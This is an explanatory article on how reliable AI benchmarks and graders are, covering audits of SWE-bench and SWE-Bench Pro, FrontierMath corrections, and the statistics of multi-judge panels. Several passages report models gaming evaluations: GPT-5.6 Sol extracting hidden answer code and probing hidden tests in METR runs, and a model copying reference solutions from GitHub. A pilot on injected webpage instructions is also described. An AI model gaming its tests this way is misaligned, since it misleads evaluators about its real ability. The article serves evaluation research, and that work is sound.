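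The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It chose them because a model had trouble with them, and tests that reject correct code are most likely to turn up among such problems. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures can't reveal.

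The flaws also make it hard to interpret a score. A model that scored 80.9% passed about 404 problems. It solved about 97% of the other 418 problems if it passed none of the 82 flawed ones, but only about 89% if it passed 31 of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered an unstated parameter from the project's release notes.

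Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The flawed tests therefore partly rewarded memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks, with requirements written by people for each one. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

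An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of these tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, auditing each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own judgments before seeing the filter's analysis and escalating disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

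The two reviews also agreed fairly well on the kinds of flaw, with a 74% overlap. But both covered only tasks the filter had already flagged, so they can't show how many broken tasks it missed.

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark had tests or instructions that were unfair to correct solutions. In the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

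If models failed every unfair task, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. Some passes must have come from lucky guesses, memory or leaked answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 percentage points on the benchmark, so the original scores contained large errors in both directions.

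OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, arguing that tests from public projects are often too strict because developers write them to check one particular change. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Scale AI's repair

Scale Labs, Scale's research group, agreed that benchmarks built from public GitHub issues have limitations, but saw them as a reason to improve SWE-Bench Pro instead of retiring it. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

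| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

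The team therefore changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of the broken share. But about half of these had only a fault in the grading setup, such as a script that ran the tests for an entire repository instead of the relevant part. The first four rows of the table, which are closer to what OpenAI counted, total 212 tasks, or 29%. That is very close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two companies may have objected to different tasks.

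Scale's last round of automated audits flagged 200 tasks (not necessarily the same 200 that OpenAI's agents identified). Twenty-three contracted engineers then decided whether each flag was justified, citing the file and line that supported their decision. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged because the instruction supposedly gave away the solution. AI auditors are useful for finding tasks that may be flawed, but their flags need this kind of review.

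When an instruction left out something the test required, the engineers added it to the instruction rather than changing the test, provided that this didn't give away the solution. In one task, an agent has to list the applications on a Mac, and the original instruction led agents to report "Sample.app" where the hidden test expected "Sample". The repaired instruction says to remove the extension. Five systems then solved the task, which no earlier setup had solved.

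A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then solved the task from the new instruction. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is better evidence than another reviewer's opinion, because it shows that the instruction was enough for a competent reader to solve the task. But it doesn't show that the tests would reject a wrong solution. In one discarded task, the tests accepted a cache that stored nothing.

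*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar standard to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set. An auditor who thinks the tests are too strict must write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests reject it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited the tasks. At least one of them upheld such a finding on 1,091 tasks, and both did on 963. Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but the models still have to judge whether the fix is reasonable.

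On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves all but four of the tasks (99.4%). This score isn't comparable with earlier ones, because Scale changed the tasks, the grading and the agents' network access at the same time. The choice of auditors may also have affected the ranking. One audit looked for unfair failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was less likely to detect a test that was unfair only to other models. The effect is probably small, since only 39 of the 200 flagged tasks were found by this audit alone.

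Neither company is neutral, as OpenAI's models compete on the benchmark and Scale publishes it. OpenAI's audit gives good reason to distrust the original scores, and Scale's changes to the tasks largely confirm the audit's findings. Scale also showed that most of the defects could be repaired. However, Dan and colleagues acknowledge that repairing the tasks cannot make models unlearn the public solutions. The new version is still useful for comparing weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%, but it can hardly separate the strongest ones.

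### Graders that miss a wrong number

An audit that starts from failures mainly finds tests that are too strict. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted errors to find tests that are too lenient. Their study, also from Scale AI, concerns agents that do office work such as writing financial memos and filling in spreadsheets. They used coding models to generate 603 grading programs, all of which gave the reference answers full marks.

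For 38 tasks, the team then changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted version, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it had so little weight in the average that total scores fell by only 0.4–10.7%. If these 38 graders are typical, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 8% of graders would fail such a document.

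Full marks for a correct answer are weak evidence that a grader works. Scale checked the tests in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro by confirming that they accept every reference solution and reject an empty one. That check is worth doing, but it would miss a test that accepts a plausible wrong solution.

Shi and colleagues recommend testing every new grader by planting a defect and confirming that the score drops. They also recommend making correct key facts a condition for passing, so that a wrong headline number fails the whole document however good the rest is. The remaining criteria can still add up to a graded score for training.

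An LLM judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for the judge had left out the charts. Once a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98. An auditor should check what the judge received before attributing a wrong score to its reasoning.

Some of the study's other evidence is weaker. The grading programs and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed, but this isn't an overall agreement rate because it leaves out the items the judge failed. Shi and colleagues also criticize a task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-using agents. The agent must compile a checklist from ten files and gets a score of either 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. The researchers call this a ranking inversion caused by the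 grading, but the leading model may have made a mistake on that task.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Each problem has a recorded answer, and if that answer is wrong, the benchmark rejects correct answers.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes it made a month later:

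| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share is well above the third that the review had flagged by May, so the early flags missed many errors. Experts had written and vetted the items, but this hadn't prevented the errors.

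If every faulty Tier 4 problem had a wrong recorded answer, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have scored at most 62% on the original set. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Comparing scores from before and after the correction therefore doesn't measure how much models improved, unless someone grades the same outputs against both sets of answers. Epoch has kept the original version available, which makes such changes easier to trace.

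### Runs in which the model cheats

Sometimes the test result is clear, but people dispute whether the model earned it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

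| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Under the standard rule, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end. The choice of rule therefore matters more here than the statistical uncertainty that researchers usually report. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.

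Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the grader. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones. In this case it also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed most.

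For training or a leaderboard, it is sensible to count the output as a failure, because it didn't meet the conditions of the task. When evaluators are judging whether a model is dangerously capable, a low estimate can be falsely reassuring. METR relied on other evidence for that judgment, including other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should also publish the results under the alternatives, as METR did.

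### The audit record

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that produced a report for each task, with the type of defect, the evidence and, where possible, a proposed fix. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and released the accepted repairs as version 2.1. The audit also drew on user reports, which maintainers can easily neglect. For example, the person who audited SWE-Bench Pro raised the problems in the benchmark's public repository and got no reply.

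A record of this kind can be short. The example below is for an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, 400 of which model A passed.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection | All 100 tasks that model A failed and a random 200 of the 400 it passed, in mixed order |
| Reviewers | Two engineers per task, with no ties to the benchmark or the model, who didn't know whether the model had passed |
| Evidence | For each flaw, the relevant line of the test and a solution that it wrongly accepts or rejects |
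| Agreement | Same decision on 270 of the 300 tasks before discussion; a third engineer decided the other 30 |
| Changes to failed tasks | 25 repaired and 15 removed, with the old and new versions and the reason for each change |
| Errors among passed tasks | 10 of the 200 solutions were wrong |
| Disputed runs | Three runs read the hidden tests and count as failures; counting them as passes would add 0.6 points |
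| Scores | 80.0% before the audit; 82.5% after it, from the same outputs |
| Versions | 1.0 remains available; scores after the audit refer to 1.1 |

The record should also show how each change affected the score. Suppose that 20 of model A's existing solutions pass once auditors repair the 25 tasks. The score rises from 400/500 to 420/500, or 84.0%. Removing the 15 unusable tasks raises it to 420/485, or 86.6%. This would be the final score if auditors checked only failures. However, the sample of passes suggests that about 5% of the original 400, or 20, were undeserved, which lowers the estimate to 400/485, or 82.5%. The 95% interval for that error rate is roughly 2% to 9%, which puts the score between about 79% and 85%.

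Auditing only the tasks that one model failed can also distort a ranking. Suppose model B also passed 400 of the original tasks, including 12 of the 15 that auditors removed. Removing those 15 tasks, before any other change, gives model A 400/485, or 82.5%, and model B 388/485, or 80.0%. The two models were tied, but A now leads by 2.5 points because the auditors looked only at its failures. Auditors should draw tasks from the failures of every model on the leaderboard, or choose them without looking at the scores, and then regrade all the models on the new version.

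## Measuring consensus among several adjudicators

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used at least six engineers per problem. When several people or models decide a disputed item, the developer needs a rule for turning their votes into a decision, and readers need to know how divided the votes were. Suppose five adjudicators each vote "accept", "reject" or "cannot decide" on each of the 120 disputes in the 1,000-item example.

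| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (all five give the same verdict) | 48 | 40% |
| Majority (three or four give the same verdict) | 54 | 45% |
| Unresolved (no verdict gets three votes) | 18 | 15% |

The developer can also report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, and should always give the panel size, because larger panels are unanimous less often. If adjudicators are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a panel of five is unanimous on 33% of items and a panel of nine on 13%.

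If every member of an odd-sized panel has to accept or reject, there is always a majority, so the unresolved share is zero, but narrow majorities are less reliable. When those five adjudicators split 5–0, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, assuming that both verdicts were equally likely to be right beforehand. At 4–1 it is right 98.5% of the time, and at 3–2 only 80%, the same as one adjudicator working alone. Requiring four votes out of five would leave about a quarter of items unresolved, but 99.1% of the decisions on the rest would be right.

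### Why alpha is low on disputed items

Disputed items are harder than average, so alpha on them is low even for a good panel. Suppose each adjudicator judges 98% of 900 easy items and 70% of 100 hard ones correctly, errors are independent, and half the items in each group are in fact correct. Alpha is 0.85 over all 1,000 items and 0.16 on the hard ones. If the disputed items are the hard ones, a report that gives only the 0.16 makes the panel look incompetent. Alpha on disputed items isn't comparable with alpha on a random sample.

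VerifyBench-Hard, the harder part of VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues, is an extreme case because it includes only answers that divided the judges. The team had 18 models produce about 1.45 million answers to reasoning questions, and five strong language models judged each one against a reference answer. The team then sampled 2,000 of the answers on which the judges split three to two. At least two people labeled each sampled answer, and another annotator settled their disagreements. After removing unsuitable items, the team had 1,000 answers, 291 correct and 709 wrong.

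When five judges split 3–2, six of the ten pairs of verdicts disagree. Observed disagreement is therefore 60% on every item in this set, while chance disagreement can't exceed about 50%. This makes the judges' alpha −0.2 or lower, however accurate they are.

The selection also distorts accuracy. At most three of the five judges can be right on any item, so their average accuracy can't exceed 60%. (Their published scores average 60.6%, so some verdicts must have changed between selection and scoring.) Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges, and gpt-oss-120b was not. Both score about 96% on the ordinary VerifyBench. On the hard set, where a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, Qwen3-32B scores 71.8% and gpt-oss-120b scores 87.9%. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in ability, but the hard set contains only items on which Qwen3-32B's own panel split.

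Choosing items on which people agree usually raises a judge's measured agreement with them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to classify chatbots' replies to users who challenged them. The judge answered four questions about each reply and, on a sample of replies, matched one expert 71% to 91% of the time, depending on the question. Where two experts agreed, it matched them 84% to 96% of the time on three of the questions, but only 44.9% of the time on the fourth, which asked whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Agreement figures therefore need a description of how the items were chosen.

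### When more votes help

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. That result depends on independence. If all five are always wrong on the same 15% of items and err independently on the rest, each judge can still be 80% accurate overall, but their majority is right at most 85% of the time.

| Five judges, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
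|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha (half of the items correct) | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unanimous items | 32.8% | 77.8% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 99.9% | 80.7% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 94.2% | 84.8% |

The panel with the blind spot scores much higher on alpha and unanimity, but it is less accurate. Its unanimous verdicts are hardly more reliable than one judge's opinion, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not raise its accuracy above 85%, however many were added.

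A standard formula expresses this loss as an effective number of votes. Mark each judge's verdict on each item as right or wrong, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. Then n judges carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the design effect that applied earlier to clustered test items. Nine judges with a ρ of 0.5 count as 9 / 5, or 1.8, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2, because the formula approaches 1 / ρ. In the blind-spot example, ρ is 0.71 and the five judges count as 1.3. The formula describes how precise the average vote is, so it doesn't give the accuracy of a majority directly.

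### How far language models share errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers on four datasets. Three of the datasets test reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and have labels from 100 people per item. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two answers is better. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

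| Dataset (1,000 items each) | ρ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of those. In the simulation with independent votes, the corresponding error rate was about 0.02%. Using models from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered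 the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the reference label is whatever most of the 100 people chose. If people split 55 to 45 and every model chooses the minority label, the models count as sharing an error. But that can't explain most of the result, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because the best judge differed between datasets and nobody could have identified it without labels.

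A larger panel at Amazon had a similar correlation but did better than its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three prompts, check whether product descriptions supported facts such as a laptop stand's color. The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gave the panel about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. Panels of three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

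The full panel agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 items, and no single judge did better. But the final labels are biased toward the panel because the team corrected only disputed labels. When the panel's majority matched the data generator's label, the team accepted that label without review, and an expert decided the other 11.1% of items. The team's own audit implies that about 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%.

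Agreement between judges is a poor guide to how far they share errors. Scarinci and colleagues' judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 (a measure for several raters that is close to alpha in large samples), while Kohli's had an alpha of 0.55 on MNLI. Their error correlations (ρ) were nevertheless almost the same. Measuring ρ requires reference labels, and in Kohli's data the effective number of votes stabilized at about 200 items.

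Other studies measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

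These percentages can't be converted into ρ. If two judges are both wrong about an accept-or-reject item, they must have given the same verdict, so the relevant question for such items is whether the judges fail on the same ones.

Forecasting studies report even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much judges of finished work would share errors, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

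### Learning weights from agreement

A majority vote treats all judges equally, which wastes information if some are much better than others. Weaver, a system from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates how much to trust each verifier with very few labels. It picks one response from many that a model has generated for the same question, as follows:

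1. Convert each verifier's score into an accept or reject vote, using a labeled 1% of the data to choose the cut-offs.
2. Drop verifiers that accept too many or too few responses for the difficulty of the dataset.
3. Estimate the error rates of the remaining verifiers from how often they vote alike.
4. Combine the votes into a probability that each response is correct, and pick the response with the highest.

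A simplified case shows how step 3 can work without labels. Suppose verifiers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether the response is correct or not. If they err independently, A and B agree on 74% of responses, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For each pair, subtract the share of disagreements from the share of agreements, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is the product of two terms of the form 2a − 1, where a is a verifier's accuracy. For A, the square of that term is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. The term is therefore 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. (This takes for granted that verifiers are right more often than wrong.)

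The method fails if verifiers share errors. Suppose B and C make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of responses, although their accuracies haven't changed. The same calculation now estimates B's accuracy at 97%, C's at 82% and A's at only 75%. A, the best verifier, gets the lowest weight because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, using 100 responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each question.

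| How the response is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Ten reward models with equal weights | 69.1% |
| Most common answer among the 100 | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

The gain is large, but only part of it comes from the weights. "Most common answer" is a vote among responses and uses no verifiers, and the equal-weight row uses ten reward models, while Weaver had a pool of 33 reward models and judges. With the same verifiers, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher than plain averaging. The method also uses some labels. Besides the labeled 1%, one refinement needs labels to group questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong responses.

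Kohli found much less benefit from learned weights. Dawid-Skene, an older method that also infers error rates from agreement, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority's 72.0%. At best, it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority and independent voting. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy hardly helped. The two studies' results probably differ because of their verifiers. Weaver's verifiers differed in success rate by up to 37.5 points, so ignoring the bad ones could help a lot. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, which left little to gain from weighting.

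### The minority veto

Majority voting also does badly when most judges err in the same direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same models had written the feedback, and people labeled all the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy.

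The team addressed this with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This raised specificity from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The next table gives the largest error across the six models in the estimated share of valid feedback, in percentage points.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
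| Majority, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repair (3.5% missing) | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after repair | 2.8 |

The missing verdicts came mostly from judges whose output didn't follow the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes to accept an item, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. The veto counts only explicit rejections, so it was largely unaffected. Anyone defining a voting rule therefore has to specify how missing votes are counted.

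The 2.8 points make the veto look more accurate than it is. With a specificity of 30.9%, it accepts 69% of invalid feedback. Its estimates are close because 92.5% of the feedback is valid, and at that rate the false rejects nearly cancel the false accepts. If 70% of a model's feedback were valid, a veto with the same error rates would overestimate that share by about 18 points. The team also needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

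A stricter veto wouldn't solve this. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting threshold could have caught it. They unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid feedback, so letting any single judge veto could reject up to 42% of it.

Jain and colleagues then corrected the estimates instead of changing the voting rule. Their method works like the Rogan-Gladen correction, but for all the judges at once. With 14 models judging each other, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 error rates. A regression finds the values that best fit the observed rates while staying close to the human labels available for some of the models.

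Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced the error to the level of the best veto, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement over the veto, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single-model errors, while the veto's 2.8 appears to be the largest of six. The regression was at least tested on models whose labels it hadn't used. It also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which Fiedler's results on MMLU-Pro contradict.

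The rules also differ in what they produce and how much labeling they need.

| Rule | Human labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | None | A decision on each item |
| Weaver | About 1% of the data | A probability for each item |
| Minority veto | Enough to choose the threshold | A decision on each item |
| Regression | All outputs of at least one model | A pass rate for each model |

The regression doesn't help settle disputes because it can't identify which items are wrong. Weaver's approach suits a panel whose members differ widely in quality, and a veto suits judges known to accept too much. With a few judges of similar quality, a simple majority is easier to explain and probably about as accurate.

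### Reporting what the panel can't settle

Panel members can all reach the same verdict for the same bad reason, so the value of their agreement has to be measured for each task. In Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen's post *Weaver*, verdicts on difficult science questions were right 91% of the time when at least 20 of more than 30 verifiers agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 100 of the accepted labels on which all 21 judges agreed, and the expert overturned none. That is better than Kohli's 9.1% error rate, though zero errors in 100 items is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%. Hidden items with known answers provide the same kind of check.

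Adjudicators should be free to leave an item undecided, and researchers should state how they count such items. Scarinci and colleagues' expert checked 400 accepted labels, overturned 12 and was unsure about six. The overturn rate is 3.0% if the unsure cases are counted as upheld or left out, and 4.5% if they are counted as overturned. Scarinci and colleagues report the rate all three ways.

In the example with five adjudicators, suppose the panel sided with the verifier on 42 of the 102 disputes it settled. The verifier also agreed with the labels on the other 880 items. Before any correction for errors among those 880, its score is 92.2% if it was wrong on all 18 unresolved items and 94.0% if it was right on all of them. With a pass target of 93%, the result depends on those 18 items. Forcing the panel to vote on them would produce a single score but hide that the verifier passed or failed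 on items the panel couldn't settle.

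## Who can validate a verifier independently

The team that built a verifier can run every test described so far on its own, and usually does. The results are more convincing if they don't rest on the team's own judgment, on closely related models or on familiar material. A validation can be independent in four ways, and having one doesn't guarantee the others:

- The reference labels don't come from the verifier's answers or from an answer key that the verifier could see.
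- More than one person sets the labels, and none of them has a stake in the result.
- No model from the verifier's own family wrote the outputs, chose the sample or settled the labels.
- The test items are new to the verifier and to the people who tuned it.

### Independent labels

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a pilot with 18 prompts that test whether a model can tell a real instruction from text that merely contains one, such as a webpage with an instruction to ignore the user. Reynolds alone wrote the prompts and the expected behavior, ran three small language models on the prompts and labeled all 54 outputs. One of those models, glm-4.7-flash, then judged the outputs, including 18 of its own, with the expected behavior in its prompt.

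One item contained two conflicting instructions about which color to name, and then an instruction to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds expected the models to point out the ambiguity, but two answered "blue" and one "green". Reynolds attributed all three failures to a lack of capability, but now considers this the weakest label in the pilot, because choosing one possible reading isn't an inability. The judge had given the same label in two of the three cases, so two of its matches were with labels Reynolds no longer defends. Without this item, its matches on the causes of failure drop from 6 of 18 to 4 of 15.

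Reynolds did not change the label, because anyone who changes a label after seeing the outputs may fit the label to those outputs. The planned remedy is to have other evaluators apply fixed written rules to the same 54 outputs. For new items, someone other than the item's author should also confirm the expected answer before any model runs.

The effect of the visible answer key is harder to assess. When Reynolds hid the key from another judge, mistral-small, agreement on whether outputs followed the stated policy fell by 16.7 percentage points. Pooling the results of three judges reduced that estimate to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7, so the true effect could be large or zero. A verifier should be tested with a reference answer if it will have one in use, and without one otherwise.

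Labels also lose their independence when an AI system decides them. InvisibleBench's *Verifier Validation Manifest* covers the verifiers of a benchmark that tests, among other things, how chatbots respond to mental-health crises and whether they diagnose or prescribe. Two of the verifiers match the reference labels on all 60 test conversations. Two people labeled these conversations, but an AI system resolved their disagreements by applying the benchmark's own rules. The manifest therefore describes the perfect score as closer to a consistency check than to a measure of agreement with people.

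The two labelers also agreed least about diagnosing and prescribing, which account for most of the serious failures on the leaderboard. A third person should have resolved those disagreements, and the developer should publish the agreement between the first two. The sample is also small, with only four of the 60 conversations failing the crisis check. A verifier that catches half of such failures would still catch all four about one time in 16.

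### Independent people

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models avoid a statistical error when they write prediction code. In one example, staff at a child-welfare hotline want to know how much risk a child would face if nobody investigated. Past records include children whose families received help after an investigation, so a model trained on all the records can underestimate the risk those children would have faced without that help. Eleven models wrote 9,240 analyses, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. One of the researchers checked the judge's verdicts on more than 400 responses.

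On the main question, whether the code estimates the right quantity, the judge and the researcher agreed on 104 of 105 responses in the core sample from newer models. This agreement is reassuring because the question can largely be answered by reading the code. They also agreed on 102 of 105 on whether the explanation described the code accurately, but kappa was zero because the judge called every explanation accurate, including the three that the researcher considered inaccurate. Three cases are too few to estimate the judge's miss rate, since a judge that catches half of such errors would miss three in a row one time in eight.

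Zhang and Coston chose the 105 responses before they had the judge's verdicts, which is good practice. But they also wrote the rubric, so high agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubric as they do. If the rubric rejected a sound statistical method, they and the judge would make the same mistake. An outside statistician could label a sample from the responses alone, first without the rubric and then with it. Disagreement in the first round would point to problems with the rubric, and disagreement in the second to unclear wording or errors in applying it.

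Even evaluators with no stake in a verifier can score it very differently. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three LLM judges decided whether each video's transcript and description supported the claim. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. Two annotators then labeled separate samples.

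| Judge | Agreement with Annotator 2 (101 claims) | Agreement with Annotator 1 (102 claims) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 90.2% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.1% | 82.4% | 11.7 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.1% | 80.4% | 9.7 points |

With a pass target of 90%, all three judges would pass against Annotator 2, but only Gemini 3 Flash would pass against Annotator 1. Chance could easily explain the gap of about 5 points between Gemini's scores against the two annotators, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's gap of nearly 12. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that Annotator 1 accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model being stricter about overstatement.

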